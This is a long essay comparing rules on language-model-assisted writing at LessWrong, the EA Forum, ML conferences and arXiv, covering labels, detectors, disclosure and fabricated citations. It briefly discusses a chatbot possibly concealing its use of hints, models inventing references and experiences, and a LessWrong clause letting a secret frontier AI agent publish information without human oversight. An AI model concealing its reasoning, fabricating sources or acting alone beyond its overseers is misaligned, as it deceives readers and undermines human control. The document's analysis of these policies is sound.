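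In *Are the LLM-writing rules here fair to non-native speakers?*, a LessWrong user who had scored over 90 on the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, described writing a comment based on their own experience of other cultures and asking a model to review the grammar and phrasing. The site removed the comment as machine-written. The user objected that a thoughtful comment could be removed because its English was too smooth, while a poor one in natural English could stay. They now edit out anything that sounds like a model and sometimes put their own non-native quirks back in. This case doesn't show how often detectors make such mistakes, but the extra work falls on people who already find writing in English exhausting.

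A professional editor replied that machine-sounding prose puts them off much more than slightly broken English does, and suggested asking only for typo fixes. Someone defending the site's rules found it sad that non-native speakers couldn't use a tool that helps them communicate, but saw no practical way to allow it only for them, since moderators would have to work out which essays qualified.

The user who raised the question also admitted that when a model changes one of their sentences and the meaning looks accurate, they assume the model must be right and their own wording wasn't native enough. Another non-native speaker felt much less wary of using AI in their own language than in English. So the people who gain most from a model's rewriting may be the least able to check it. Grunewald suggests that they write in their first language and have a model translate. This doesn't completely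 solve the problem, but it leaves them with an original that says exactly what they meant.

### When the words only carry a result

Another commenter on Mills's post lets Claude write most of a research paper, reasoning that the words are "just a means to convey some results" and nobody reads a paper for its prose. They do the same for technical specifications. They wouldn't do it for a blog essay or a chapter of their book, because Claude can't understand their ideas better than they do until they have expressed them clearly themselves.

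One person who replied accepted this argument for papers of the form "I ran experiment X and found Y", but warned that Claude tends to overclaim. Preventing that can take so much effort that they often think writing the text themselves would have been easier. They also pointed out that many papers contain more than a result, and in those they want the author's own ideas in the author's own words.

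In alignment research it is often hard to separate a result from its wording, so choosing the wording is part of the research. In the quiz experiment, the count of 200 out of 500 is the same whoever writes it up, but a paper can say that in the other 300 answers the chatbot "didn't mention" the hint, "ignored" it or "concealed" it. These are three different findings, and "concealed" attributes an intention to the chatbot that the count can't establish.

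Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, writes everything himself that expresses an opinion or uses "I" (Willison, 2026). He lets a model draft a README, the page that introduces a software project, but he removes claims such as "This is designed to help make code easier to maintain", because the model has made up the reason. Even this functional text contained a claim that only the author could make. The methods section of a paper contains many similar reasons, such as why the researcher chose these questions or stopped at 500.

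### Knowing what you endorse

All these arguments depend on authors being able to tell whether a sentence matches what they believe. In his exchange with the LessWrong moderators, Nanda proposed that authors should be able to say they stand by a piece "as much as if I'd written it myself". He says that most of the phrasing in his posts is his own and that he would cut anything from the model that he considered false testimony.

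A LessWrong moderator agreed that this is roughly the standard the site applies, but has been surprised by how badly people judge whether they meet it. The moderator said that many users with high karma, the site's measure of standing, also get it wrong, less often than new users but still too often. Another participant basically didn't trust people to make this judgment, and expected it to get harder as models become more persuasive.

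The mistake is easy to make because a text contains many claims besides its facts. One user defended a post by saying that the facts and structure came from a handwritten draft and that the model had only made the prose flow. A moderator replied that a model asked to do this adds a lot of its own, because readers often learn more from qualifiers and connecting words than from the facts.

Suppose the researcher's notes say that the chatbot left the hint out of its reasoning on 300 questions, and the model drafting her paper writes that the chatbot "therefore" used the hint without admitting it. She may approve the sentence because the number is correct and the claim sounds reasonable. But the chatbot could have answered many of those questions without a hint, so her experiment doesn't support the "therefore". She might have noticed this if she had written the sentence herself.

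Stafiniak's essay contains a small example of an author correcting a model's mistake. According to its postscript, a friend challenged him and Claude after reading a draft. Stafiniak added a correction in square brackets, saying that Claude had jumped to conclusions and that the friend hadn't seen this article. He could correct the mistake because he knew what his friend had read. He would have had more trouble with an invented detail about a book he half remembered.

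In the same postscript, Stafiniak asks who is responsible for how confidently the text states its claims. He admits that readers normally use this to work out what an author really thinks, and that knowing a text is co-written doesn't restore the information. He plans to distinguish more clearly between theses he would defend under pressure and theses he is trying out. He also says that some of his articles follow an argument because it's interesting, even if neither he nor Claude would stake a reputation on it. Such articles don't meet Nanda's standard. That may be fine for openly speculative philosophy, which readers can assess for themselves, but readers of an experimental paper have to trust the author about how the work was done.

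The evidence that experienced authors misjudge their own drafts isn't strong. The moderators offered impressions and no counts, and they are more likely to question authors whose posts already look machine-written. Authors also misjudge text they wrote alone. One commenter thought purely human writing wouldn't meet the standard either, and another replied that the problem is much worse with models. Neither side cites a fair test, which would mean asking authors, some weeks after publication, to defend randomly chosen sentences from posts they wrote with and without a model.

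One LessWrong moderator wants stricter rules than the site has, but still accepts methods like Nanda's, which begin and end with a lot of human work, especially if the result is indistinguishable from human writing. The moderator asks authors to vouch for more than the truth of each statement, because posting it also implies that it's interesting and worth adding to the conversation. An author can sincerely believe every word of a paragraph that is padding. The moderator thinks more than three-quarters of LessWrong users would be wrong to give a model a significant part in their writing. The exceptions would mostly be people who have written several well-received posts, or obviously could.

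Another moderator offered a compromise in which authors who have used a model heavily but stand behind the result can ask the site's staff to check the post before it goes up. The first-question rule in the Columbia University lab policy is a more direct test, and a supervisor can apply it before a paper goes out. On a forum, the question usually has to wait for the comments, and it comes up only if a reader doubts the relevant sentence.

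## The case for labelling machine-written text: the forum rules

If authors can't reliably judge their own machine drafts, a site can let readers judge them instead. On this view, a model may write as much of a post as the author likes, provided readers can see that it did. They can learn this from a disclosure, which is the author's own statement of how they used a model, or from a label, which the author or the site puts on the text. LessWrong and the EA Forum have both adopted this view, but both had to replace their first rules, LessWrong after a year and the EA Forum after two months.

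### LessWrong's first rules

Gwern's proposal, *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, already set a looser standard for marked samples than for machine text people post as their own. Gwern wanted the site to downvote and ban anyone who posts unmarked machine text without improving it, as it would a spammer.

*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, adopted on 24 March 2025, barred first-time writers from using any model text. Established users could use it if they added significant value beyond what the model produced, met a high standard of quality and vouched for everything in the result. As a rough guide, they had to spend at least one minute per 50 words, leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid the stock style of an AI assistant.

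Under the rule, the researcher's 2,000-word post about hints in quiz questions needs 40 minutes of work. Reading it once at 250 words a minute takes eight minutes, so she would have time for two careful readings and a fair amount of editing. But the guide didn't make clear which work counted. In September 2025, a moderator who was considering rewriting it leaned towards counting only the time an author spends copy-editing the output, and not the time spent thinking beforehand or guiding the model. The moderator thought this would make Buck Shlegeris's post, which he wrote with Claude from a detailed outline, break the rule, and wasn't sure that it should.

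The rules were much looser for text that authors marked as machine-written. Authors could include an unedited chat transcript in a labelled collapsible section, as long as the post made sense with the section closed. They could also quote a model if they were analysing its output and gave some details of how they had produced it. Alignment researchers often need to quote models this way, such as in a post about whether a chatbot mentions hints.

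The style condition probably ended up mattering most because moderators can tell whether a draft sounds like ChatGPT, but not whether its author understood it or spent 40 minutes on it. When LessWrong announced new rules in March 2026, its moderators wrote that this condition had turned the old rules into a "de-facto ban on LLM use". They had enforced it fairly consistently against new users and very inconsistently against existing ones.

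Two posts from 2025 show how the inconsistency arose. A lawyer who writes about AI used a model to edit one of the most upvoted posts of its week, and a moderator publicly objected to that level of machine writing. The same moderator disliked the prose of Shlegeris's post but hadn't noticed that a model had helped with it, and took not noticing as a sign that the post was acceptable. The lawyer's post also had more upvotes, and popular posts set an example for others. These reasons are sensible, but authors couldn't have worked them out from the rules.

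### Content blocks

Since March 2026, LessWrong has required authors to put "LLM output" in a content block, a passage in a different font under a header that names the model. The term covers text that a model wrote, even if a person edited it afterwards, and text that a person wrote and a model then substantially edited. The moderators define "substantially" only in a footnote, where they say they'll know it when they see it. Authors don't need a block for code, for their own text that a model lightly edited, or for their own writing about facts, arguments and examples that they found with a model's help.

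The moderators based the policy on TsviBT's testimony argument, but they don't rely on his claim that a model's text has no mind behind it. For them it is enough that the author didn't write the text. They compare this with plagiarism, in which an author takes credit for another person's work and also misleads readers about what the author believes.

LessWrong enforces the rule with a detector that ignores text inside the blocks. It now automatically rejects an established user's post if the remaining text scores above a threshold, as it already did with new users' posts. The moderators also announced that they would lower the threshold. LessWrong is still unlikely to approve a new user's post that consists mostly of blocks, because it treats a first post rather like a job application. Established users may try such a post if they are confident that people will want to read it.

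Moderators describe the 2026 policy as almost strictly more permissive than the 2025 rules, while some users call it a ban. It is more permissive in that authors can now publish long machine-written passages in the main body of a post. But it is stricter about some edited drafts. If an established user spent 40 minutes reworking a machine draft until it no longer sounded like one, the result met the 2025 rules, but under the wording of the 2026 policy it belongs in a labelled block. Established users have also lost the benefit of lax enforcement, which they may notice more than any change in the wording.

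How the policy applies depends heavily on the moderators' comments. Suppose the researcher dictates her post, as Neel Nanda does, and has a model clean up the transcript. Nanda thought the policy would make him put such posts in a block. Oliver Habryka, a site administrator, replied that he hadn't had transcription in mind when he considered the policy, and that lightly edited transcripts don't need a block. She can also let a model suggest moving a section earlier or later. Nanda proposed exempting text "written or dictated by a human", and Habryka thought that seemed reasonable. The exemption is in the comments, though, so someone who reads only the policy could easily miss it.

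If she types the post herself and has a model check her spelling, she doesn't need a block either. But Geng and colleagues found that models tend to revise heavily even when asked for a light revision. If she pastes in the corrected version without comparing it with her own, she may publish several rewritten sentences in a row, which LessWrong counts as heavy editing. She can avoid this by asking the model for a list of errors and typing the corrections herself.

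Borrowed phrases are a harder case, because under the policy, text in which you "borrow language" from a model no longer counts as human-written. One user imagined describing an experience to a model, liking its phrase "having reached equilibrium" and using it in a post. The user presumed those three words wouldn't need a block, but asked what would count as borrowed language. Another user thought the rule was unworkable, since people who talk to models all the time will pick up terms from them and can't mark every use. A moderator answered that the rule applies to whole phrases, such as the headings that ChatGPT and Claude tend to write, but not to single terms or useful concepts. So the researcher may adopt a model's term for answers that leave out the hint, but she would be borrowing language if she copied its heading, "The Silence Is the Signal".

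The policy works worst for a post that a writer and Claude write together over several hours, until she can no longer tell which sentences are hers. She could put the whole post in a block labelled "LLM+Human", as a moderator advised a user who wanted to publish a heavily edited summary of a conversation with a model. She could also ask the staff to check the post and let her leave the block out. One commenter objected that good writing of this kind almost never divides into human blocks and AI blocks, and a moderator agreed that the feature doesn't fit such cases neatly. The team was considering letting authors show the prompt and how much a person had edited the output.

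The March 2026 policy still appears to be in force as of December 2026. The Alignment Forum has no known rule of its own, but everything on it also appears on LessWrong, so LessWrong's policy covers it.

### Posts by AI agents

When the rules changed, the moderators kept the part of the 2025 version in which they address AI agents directly. An agent may type text and click the submit button, but the main author must be an existing human account. The account's owner has to put substantial thought, effort and time into the post and vouch for it.

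*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* makes one exception, for an agent that has information that is not widely known and a "thought-through belief" that publishing it will substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future. Such an agent may post without a human collaborator, even if someone would prefer to keep the information secret. The exception is more likely to apply if the agent is the only copy of itself, if most experts would place its capabilities at or beyond the frontier of AI, and if the public doesn't know it exists. An agent that isn't sure can contact a moderator.

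This exception is in effect a whistleblowing clause for a secret AI system. The rules give no method for moderators to tell a real case from a hoax, which would be much easier to produce. One reader asked LessWrong to extend the exception to information that benefits animals or AI systems. Another replied that it already covers such information in practice, because many people care about both.

The EA Forum has a simpler rule for agents. It tentatively allows bots whose usernames contain "(bot)", and its moderators ban any that post spam or generally poor content.

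### The EA Forum tries disclosure, then a detector

The EA Forum at first relied on authors to disclose AI use. *Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure* (Fairless, 2026) had argued in February that transparency requires people to say when they use AI to communicate, and that the forum should make this a norm. The post opened by disclosing that Fairless had drafted and edited the text and had used Claude and Grammarly for a light copyedit.

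On 7 May, the forum's moderators began requiring authors to say at the top of a post if model text made up more than 10% of it. Tremlett and Francis (2026), in *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, explain that the moderators decided against a ban because some writers find models very helpful and some readers don't mind the results. They also didn't want to leave the matter to votes, because many machine-written posts look worth reading, and readers waste time on them before discovering that they contain a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, or none. One user disagreed, saying that people can skim such a post and downvote it quickly.

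Within two months, the moderators had seen disclosure fail in two ways. People who hadn't used a model, or had used one only for research, added disclosures that nobody needed. Meanwhile, low-effort machine-written posts opened with a statement that the author had substantially edited the text and endorsed it. Conscientious authors over-disclose to be safe, while a false claim of editing takes no effort to make and is hard to disprove.

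The moderators had been using the detector Pangram to decide whether posts needed a disclosure, and had found it remarkably accurate. Since 3 July 2026, the forum has run Pangram on every post and chosen the label automatically. A post gets no label or one of three: "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators chose broad categories so that the system wouldn't depend on exact scores. Authors may still describe how they used a model, but they don't have to. Comments and short informal posts get no labels, though the moderators would appreciate a disclosure there.

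Authors can see their label before publishing by saving a draft and waiting a few seconds for the scan. This lets them challenge a mistake before readers see it, but it also lets someone with a machine-written draft keep rewording it until the label disappears. An author who disagrees with a label can email the moderators, or report their own post and explain why the label is wrong. Tremlett and Francis don't say what evidence would settle a dispute, but an early draft or a recording of the dictation seems most useful to keep.

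A label doesn't hide a post. Separately, the moderators move poor or off-topic posts from the front page to the author's personal blog, and they find that fully machine-written posts are overwhelmingly likely to be one or the other. Their examples show that they judge the result more than the method. They recommend turning spoken notes into bullet points, then an essay, then bullet points again with a model's help, if the post turns out well. They discourage giving a model an outline and posting its essay unedited, and in that example the post turns out badly.

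Both forums now depend on detectors, but a false positive has different consequences on each. If the researcher writes every word of her post and the detector flags it anyway, LessWrong rejects the post, while the EA Forum publishes it with a false label. The EA Forum's moderators set their bands so that some posts with a little model text go unlabelled. LessWrong, where a false positive does more harm, lowered its threshold to catch more model text.

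### What a label can tell readers

Nanda objected mainly that LessWrong's block gives very different kinds of help the same mark. A post that someone dictated and then edited looks the same as one they requested from a model in a single sentence. He would rather let authors choose from a scale. Another user proposed separate marks for unedited model text, transcription, heavy editing by a model, model drafts edited by a person, and mixed writing. A moderator replied that they were considering more nuanced labels, but that each addition makes the system harder for authors and readers to understand.

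A moderator raised a more basic problem with scales in reply to Nanda. Authors on LessWrong often report their own experiences, such as being surprised by a result, and a model can invent these. Knowing that a post is 50% machine-written doesn't help readers decide which experiences really happened.

The EA Forum's bands have this weakness too. Suppose the researcher's post has the label "Partly AI-written" and contains the sentence "We chose the questions before seeing any results." The label gives readers some reason to doubt the sentence, but they can't tell whether she wrote it. A content block would show them, if she used it honestly. The EA Forum's label works without her honesty, but only if the wording looks machine-made, so Nanda's four posts, which LessWrong's detector scored at 0.0, would probably get no label. Neither system shows whether the author checked the sentence and believes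 it, which matters more than who wrote it.

### Labels as warnings

Many readers treat a label as advice to skip the text. Nanda expected to read a labelled block as "high probability of slop", and said that if he'd had to label his popular posts, he would have broken the rule or published them on a personal blog. Another user thought LessWrong's system was fine because the blocks were subtle enough that authors would use them without much hesitation, and the user would then "know who to ignore".

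If readers skip labelled text, authors with something good to say may avoid the label by writing the text themselves, publishing elsewhere or hiding the model's part. The remaining labelled text would then be worse on average, which would give readers more reason to skip it. Automatic labels are harder to avoid, but authors can still reword a draft until the detector misses it. It is unclear how strong this effect is. Some posts that consist entirely of a content block have received upvotes, and neither forum's policy gives figures on how labels affect readership.

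On the EA Forum, the argument was mostly about where the disclosure should go. A user called Austin objected that the first line of an essay should draw readers in or tell them something important, and that the warning box was scaring people into disclosing mere copyediting. Toby Tremlett answered that disclosure is for readers, who shouldn't have to get halfway through a post before learning that a model wrote it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another user, thought that a notice at the top implied something was slightly bad about the post, so authors might choose a method that needed no notice even if it made their posts worse. Tremlett acknowledged that he had wanted to slightly discourage using AI for final drafts, but expected worse posts to be fairly rare. Cotton-Barratt also suggested a very short scale from "zero" to "major", which is close to what the forum adopted in July.

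In the comments on *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (2026), Nick Laing, who wants stricter rules, compared labels to the list of ingredients on a food packet. Shoppers have a right to know what they are buying, whether or not the ingredients are bad. Cotton-Barratt countered that we need the list because we can't see what is in the food, whereas all the words of a post are in front of us. This counterargument works for an argument that readers can follow step by step, but not for the researcher's statement that the transcripts she read looked typical, because her readers can't see whether she read them. Accuracy aside, Laing also wants labels because he values contact with another person's mind for its own sake. He doubts that arguing can settle this between him and people who care only about the ideas.

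Habryka had tried to avoid the warning effect by making LessWrong's block subtle, and many readers didn't see it. The moderators' announcement included a block in which Claude Opus 4.6 described the new features and called the block "visually distinct". The text inside the block was in a sans-serif font and the rest of the post was in a serif one. Several commenters thought Claude had written only one sentence or paragraph, and one nearly complained that the announcement broke its own policy. Gwern had independently tried the same font change for editorial insertions, but even he often missed it, so he switched to a more distinctive font. One reader's feed reader dropped the formatting altogether.

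Habryka replied that readers don't always need to know who wrote what. He wanted curious readers to be able to find out, and thought anyone could do so within five seconds by looking for the start and end of the block. He also thought a more obtrusive design would discourage authors from using it. A colleague thought Habryka found the block easy to see because he had designed it. Another moderator wanted it to look like a quotation, so that people skimming the post wouldn't mistake a model's text for the author's. The quotation design seems better, because the label is supposed to inform readers who don't suspect anything, and they won't look for the end of a block.

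Shortly before LessWrong introduced the policy, someone who wanted to use Claude to do alignment research raised another objection. Why should they spend weeks guiding the model if their write-up would be put in the same category as careless machine text? Good automated research would have to overcome readers' prejudice as well as be correct. A moderator answered that LessWrong objects only to unmarked machine prose, not to research that models largely carried out. If the work is good, an expert has to verify it anyway, and can then write it up or use their reputation to get people to read it. This answer is reasonable for people who know such an expert, but less helpful to unknown researchers, whose labelled posts readers are most likely to skip.

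### Unchecked facts

Some users think the forums are labelling the wrong thing. One LessWrong commenter said it was far more important to know whether a model had supplied the facts than whether it had supplied the words, and suggested flagging any fact from a model that nobody had independently verified. Brad West argued similarly on the EA Forum that an author who checks every claim but works through many versions of the text with a model is likely to get a label, while one who accepts a model's mistaken research and writes it up in their own words is not.

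Someone replied on LessWrong that people have always been able to search carelessly or trust a bad source, and that the author is at fault each time. The original commenter partly agreed, but thought that many people overestimate how reliable models are, so confidently stated errors are now more common in posts. Laing worries less about bad research, which readers can evaluate and vote on, than about readers being unable to tell whose words they are reading.

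Votes don't always catch errors, though. LessWrong's moderators had curated, or specially recommended, a post about solar storms whose author had used language models in the research. When commenters on the new policy questioned this choice, a moderator defended it, saying people had convinced themselves for basically no good reason that the post was full of major errors. Someone then reported showing the post to an expert, who said the plasma physics was mostly wrong. The moderator tentatively accepted that the post had more errors than they would have wanted, but still thought its main thesis was fine and most objections to the use of models missed the point.

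A content block would not have prevented this, because the policy exempts research done with a model if a person writes the text. The 2025 rules were better in this respect, because authors who used AI for writing assistance had to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand. The LessWrong policy that replaced them doesn't include this requirement. The EA Forum still discourages authors from using a model's statistics without checking them, but only as a recommendation. Its detector can't catch a false statistic that an author has put in their own words, because the text looks like any other human writing.

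## The case for holding authors responsible: the conference rules

Machine learning conferences mostly let authors write a paper with any tool they like, then hold them responsible for everything in it. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a model or a person wrote a false sentence, because the authors put their names on the paper. Readers therefore don't need labels like the ones on the forums.

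### From a ban to responsibility

Before the conferences adopted these rules, ICML's 2023 call for papers prohibited text generated by a language model unless it was part of the paper's experimental analysis. ChatGPT was less than two months old at the time. VentureBeat quoted a PhD candidate in Toronto who didn't understand the "blanket ban", because models also had legitimate uses, such as helping non-native speakers like the candidate.

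ICML's *Clarification on Large Language Model Policy LLM* then explained that authors could still use a model to edit or polish their own text. Nobody had settled whether a model's text was new or merely derived from existing work, or who owned it. The organizers wanted to guard against problems such as plagiarism, and they were cautious because their decisions affected researchers' careers. Because machine-written text was hard to detect, they planned to investigate only papers that someone had raised serious concerns about.

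arXiv took a different approach at about the same time. As UKSG (2023) reported, it decided that a program couldn't be an author because it can't take responsibility for a paper's contents. That leaves the people who sign. According to Research Information, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, has since spelled out that each author is responsible for all of a paper, "irrespective of how the contents were generated".

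### What the conferences require now

The main conferences now agree about responsibility but not about disclosure. NeurIPS welcomed any tool in 2025 and does the same in its 2026 main track handbook. It also applies this rule to its evaluations and datasets track. ICML, which lists safety among its topics, allowed models for both writing and research in 2026. That year, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of models. For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires a disclosure section, which doesn't count towards the page limit.

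| Rule | What authors may do | What they must disclose | What ICML, ICLR or NeurIPS may punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | Use any tool | Models that are an important, original or non-standard part of the method | Unverified references from a model, by revoking publication |
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Use any tool | The same | Fabricated citations, as a breach of the Code of Conduct |
| ICML 2026 | Use models for writing and research | Nothing, though ICML encourages authors to explain notable uses in their methodology | Low-quality machine-written papers, by rejecting all papers by any of their authors |
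| ICLR 2026 | Use models for anything from grammar to a whole piece of research, if a human author is accountable | Any use | Undisclosed use and substantial falsehoods, by desk rejection |
| ICLR 2027 | Use models throughout | Listed research tasks, but drafting and editing only as a recommendation | Substantial falsehoods, plagiarism and misrepresentation, by desk rejection |

Suppose the researcher turns her quiz experiment into a paper and has Claude draft the text from her outline. The NeurIPS main track doesn't require her to disclose this. She would have to describe a model's role in the method if it was important, for example if a model had read the 500 transcripts and counted those that mention the hint. ICML would encourage her to describe that role but wouldn't require it. ICLR's 2026 rule would have required her to disclose even a grammar check.

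ICML asks for the least disclosure but threatens the widest penalty, a desk rejection (rejection without full review) that can spread to other papers. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) warns that a single low-quality machine-written submission may lead to the desk rejection of every paper that any of its authors submitted. A professor with twelve submissions could lose them all over one paper written with a student, even without knowing how the student wrote it. This gives senior authors a strong reason to read what they sign, but the announcement doesn't say how bad a paper has to be to trigger the penalty. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) explains that ICML desk-rejected 497 papers in 2026 because reviewers had used models in their reviews after agreeing not to, not because of how the papers were written.

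ICLR's 2027 rule requires authors to disclose whether a model proposed hypotheses, gave feedback on experiments, interpreted results or helped write proofs. It only recommends disclosure if a model drafted parts of the paper or made it more readable. If Claude's criticism led the researcher to rerun her count on the hard questions, she has to disclose that, but not that Claude wrote the paper. LessWrong's policy instead requires her to mark Claude's text, but not its contribution to the experiment. For an experimental paper, ICLR's choice seems better, because a bad interpretation usually does more harm than borrowed wording.

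ICLR doesn't draw the line between ideas and wording consistently, though. Translation is on the required list, so someone who writes every sentence in Chinese and has Claude translate it faces a stricter rule than someone who gives Claude twenty bullet points. ICLR doesn't explain why. Finding literature and formatting references are on the recommended list, although both can introduce fabricated citations.

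### Fabricated citations

A model that writes a reference from memory produces a plausible title, authors and venue without checking that the work exists. If the researcher asks for a paragraph on earlier experiments with hints, she may get two real papers and a fake one that combines the first paper's title with the second paper's authors.

This can also happen to people who have done the reading. In the statistics blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica describes a friend who was rushing to meet a deadline and gave a model a complete and correct list of references to reformat. The model added a paper that doesn't exist, supposedly by the friend and some renowned researchers, and the friend noticed only after submitting.

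GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection software, looked for fabricated citations in 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, GPTZero confirmed at least 100 in 51 papers, about 1% of those it checked. One paper had 15, and another cited work by "John Doe and Jane Smith". GPTZero was promoting a new citation checker, but anyone can verify examples like these. The count doesn't show how much worse models have made the problem, since GPTZero acknowledged that papers contained wrong citations before language models and gave no earlier rate.

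*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found about 300 papers with fabricated citations at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), half of them at EMNLP 2025. At least three reviewers should have read each of those papers. But the paper explains that reviewers often have to assess many papers on unfamiliar topics in a short time, and may have their own submissions rejected if their reviews are late. Under that pressure, they are unlikely to look up every reference.

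In 2025, NeurIPS warned authors that it could revoke the publication of a paper containing model-generated references that nobody had verified. The NeurIPS board was much more cautious after GPTZero published its findings. In a statement that Jessica quotes, the board said that even if 1.1% of papers contained such references, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". It said authors might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked for a formatted reference.

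Jessica objects that a fabricated reference is as serious as a fabricated experimental result, even if it is the only one and got there by accident, because authors cite work to support their claims. She argues that authors who don't check a model's references either don't know that models invent them, which is hard to believe of machine learning researchers, or don't prioritize getting the facts right. She doesn't much mind whether NeurIPS lets the 2025 authors correct their papers, but she wanted it to say clearly that it wouldn't tolerate fabricated references in future.

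The board is right that a fabricated reference in the introduction doesn't invalidate a proof. But readers of most experimental papers can't check everything the authors did and have to assume they were careful. A fabricated reference is evidence that they weren't. The evidence is stronger against an author with fifteen fabricated references than against Jessica's friend, who had chosen every other reference correctly. One commenter on her post blames a wider habit of treating citations as a formality, which would explain why some authors are happy to leave them to a model.

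ACL was much stricter with its 2026 conference. Its chairs rejected more than 100 papers they had already accepted, after finding during final checks that the papers cited non-existent work. In ACL's statement on the rejections, the chairs said that software flagged suspicious references and senior members of the programme committee then confirmed that the works didn't exist. The chairs also said that inventing a reference yourself and letting a model invent it were equally unacceptable. ACL's executive later decided that the affected papers had to go through the normal resubmission process.

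The responsibility view works well here because the chairs didn't have to find out who had written what, and authors can easily protect themselves. Looking up fifty references at a minute each takes less than an hour. But the penalty is the same however serious the offence. Jessica's friend would have lost the paper, just like someone who had a model make up the whole literature review.

### arXiv's bans and limits

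arXiv permits authors to use models as long as they disclose it, but it treats unchecked output even more severely than ACL does. In May 2026, Dietterich announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they hadn't checked what a model wrote. 404 Media reports his examples, which include fabricated references and a leftover note telling the author to replace a table's illustrative data with real numbers. Dietterich draws the opposite conclusion from the NeurIPS board, writing that with such evidence "we can't trust anything in the paper". After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue has to accept the authors' papers before they can post them on arXiv.

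In practice, arXiv has some discretion. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, and that only some will need to submit peer-reviewed work first, typically three papers. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be on the paper. But if a physics collaboration of thousands had one bad submission, arXiv would let the collaboration find and punish the member who posted it instead of suspending everyone. Joint responsibility is more realistic for a paper with four authors, who could each read the whole text.

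*Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that arXiv may find it impossible to police at scale. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Gault, 2026). Its volunteer moderators can't check that many papers closely, even if someone is responsible for each one.

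arXiv has therefore also adopted rules that restrict careful authors along with careless ones. Since October 2025, as its notice *Attention Authors* (2025) explains, computer scientists can post review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them. The Decoder reports that arXiv was responding to a flood of such papers, many of them machine-generated. The rule also affects an alignment researcher who surveys the field or argues for a research agenda, even if she writes every word herself.

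Elazar and Antoniak tested the reasoning behind this rule. They confirmed that model text was more common in reviews, but they also found almost six times as many machine-written papers of other kinds, which the rule misses. They estimated that the rule could halve the number of papers in computers and society, a field that includes some work on AI's social effects.

In January 2026, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. Since October, each author may submit at most two papers a month and have at most three active submissions at a time. Dietterich said that a fairly small share of authors were taking up much of the moderators' time with large numbers of poor papers. arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is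 too short to judge the cap, and total submissions can still rise under it if more people submit one or two papers each.

### A conference track that required human writing

All these penalties depend on mistakes that someone can find. Suppose Claude's draft says that the researcher chose her quiz questions before seeing any results, but she actually replaced some afterwards. She doesn't notice the error. She is responsible for it under every rule in the table, but reviewers can't tell from the paper that the statement is false. They also can't tell whether she read the draft closely or skimmed it, so a careless author who looks up every reference is unlikely to be penalized.

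The chairs of the NeurIPS 2026 position paper track decided that holding authors responsible wasn't enough. They required position papers, which argue for a view, to be "substantially written by human authors". Authors could use models in their research, but in the paper itself they could use them only for copy-editing and similarly minor changes. They also had to state how they had used AI and confirm that they had followed the rule.

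The chairs accept that authors can use a model responsibly, by verifying every line and using it only to rephrase their own ideas. But reviewers who get an obviously machine-written paper can't know whether its authors did this. The chairs considered it inadequate to take the authors' word for it, because so many papers seemed to break the rule. If reviewers check the text themselves, the authors have passed that work on to volunteers. The text may also be slick and still depart from what the authors meant, and if it is good, it's unclear who should get the credit. The chairs argue that a practice with these drawbacks has to benefit the research community, and they don't think having a model write the final paper does.

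This is a good argument about effort, but it's a little odd that NeurIPS applies it only to position papers. Reviewers can judge much of a position paper's argument by reading it, but they have to trust main-track authors about how they ran their experiments. The stricter rule makes more sense if working out the wording is a large part of the contribution, as it often is in a position paper.

To check compliance, the chairs used Pangram, a detector that divides a paper into passages of about 250 to 350 words and reports the percentage it classifies as machine-written. It flagged every passage in 273 of the 969 submissions, or 28.2%, compared with 8.2% of the previous year's. It flagged fewer than half the passages in each of 159 pre-ChatGPT papers from a conference with similar subject matter.

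But a small amount of machine text can get a long passage flagged, so the chairs switched to passages of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The change also made the detector miss more machine text. Of ten position papers ChatGPT wrote for the test, only seven still scored 90% or more.

The chairs also took ten human-written passages and had GPT 5.5 work on them in various ways. The detector flagged none of those with permitted edits, such as proofreading, and did flag text that the model had written from a one-sentence plan. They then desk-rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, normally without appeal:

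- 77 scored at least 90%.
- 79 scored at least 80% and had authors with other suspicious submissions, for example a co-author on another rejected paper.
- 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had denied using AI or hadn't filled in the declaration.

Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90%, and their authors had until 15 June to show that they had complied.

Outright false accusations were probably rare. The chairs cite audits in which Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of human-written texts, which would be about one paper in 969. The error rate for text with permitted editing is less certain, because ten passages are too few to establish it. There were no errors in those ten, but the true rate per passage could still be as high as 26% (the 95% upper bound). The risk to a whole paper should be lower, because a paper needed many flagged passages to be rejected. The 22 rejections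 at the 50% threshold are the most worrying, because an author who truthfully declared no AI use would have been worse off than one who admitted some.

Authors who appealed had to provide a version history showing the paper before the model's edits, just after the most substantial ones, and as submitted. They also had to show that the model had added no new substance and that people had checked the result. This is close to a different rule from one that allows only proofreading. If the researcher wrote a full draft, had Claude reword every paragraph and then checked each one, her history might satisfy the chairs even though she had gone well beyond proofreading. Someone who developed the argument in conversation with Claude would have no earlier draft to show, even if they firmly believed the result.

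The chairs expect this kind of record to become standard. Unlike a signature, it would give reviewers evidence of how an author produced the text, but someone would have to read it. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, according to The Decoder. At ten minutes per submission, checking the records would take about 3,600 hours.

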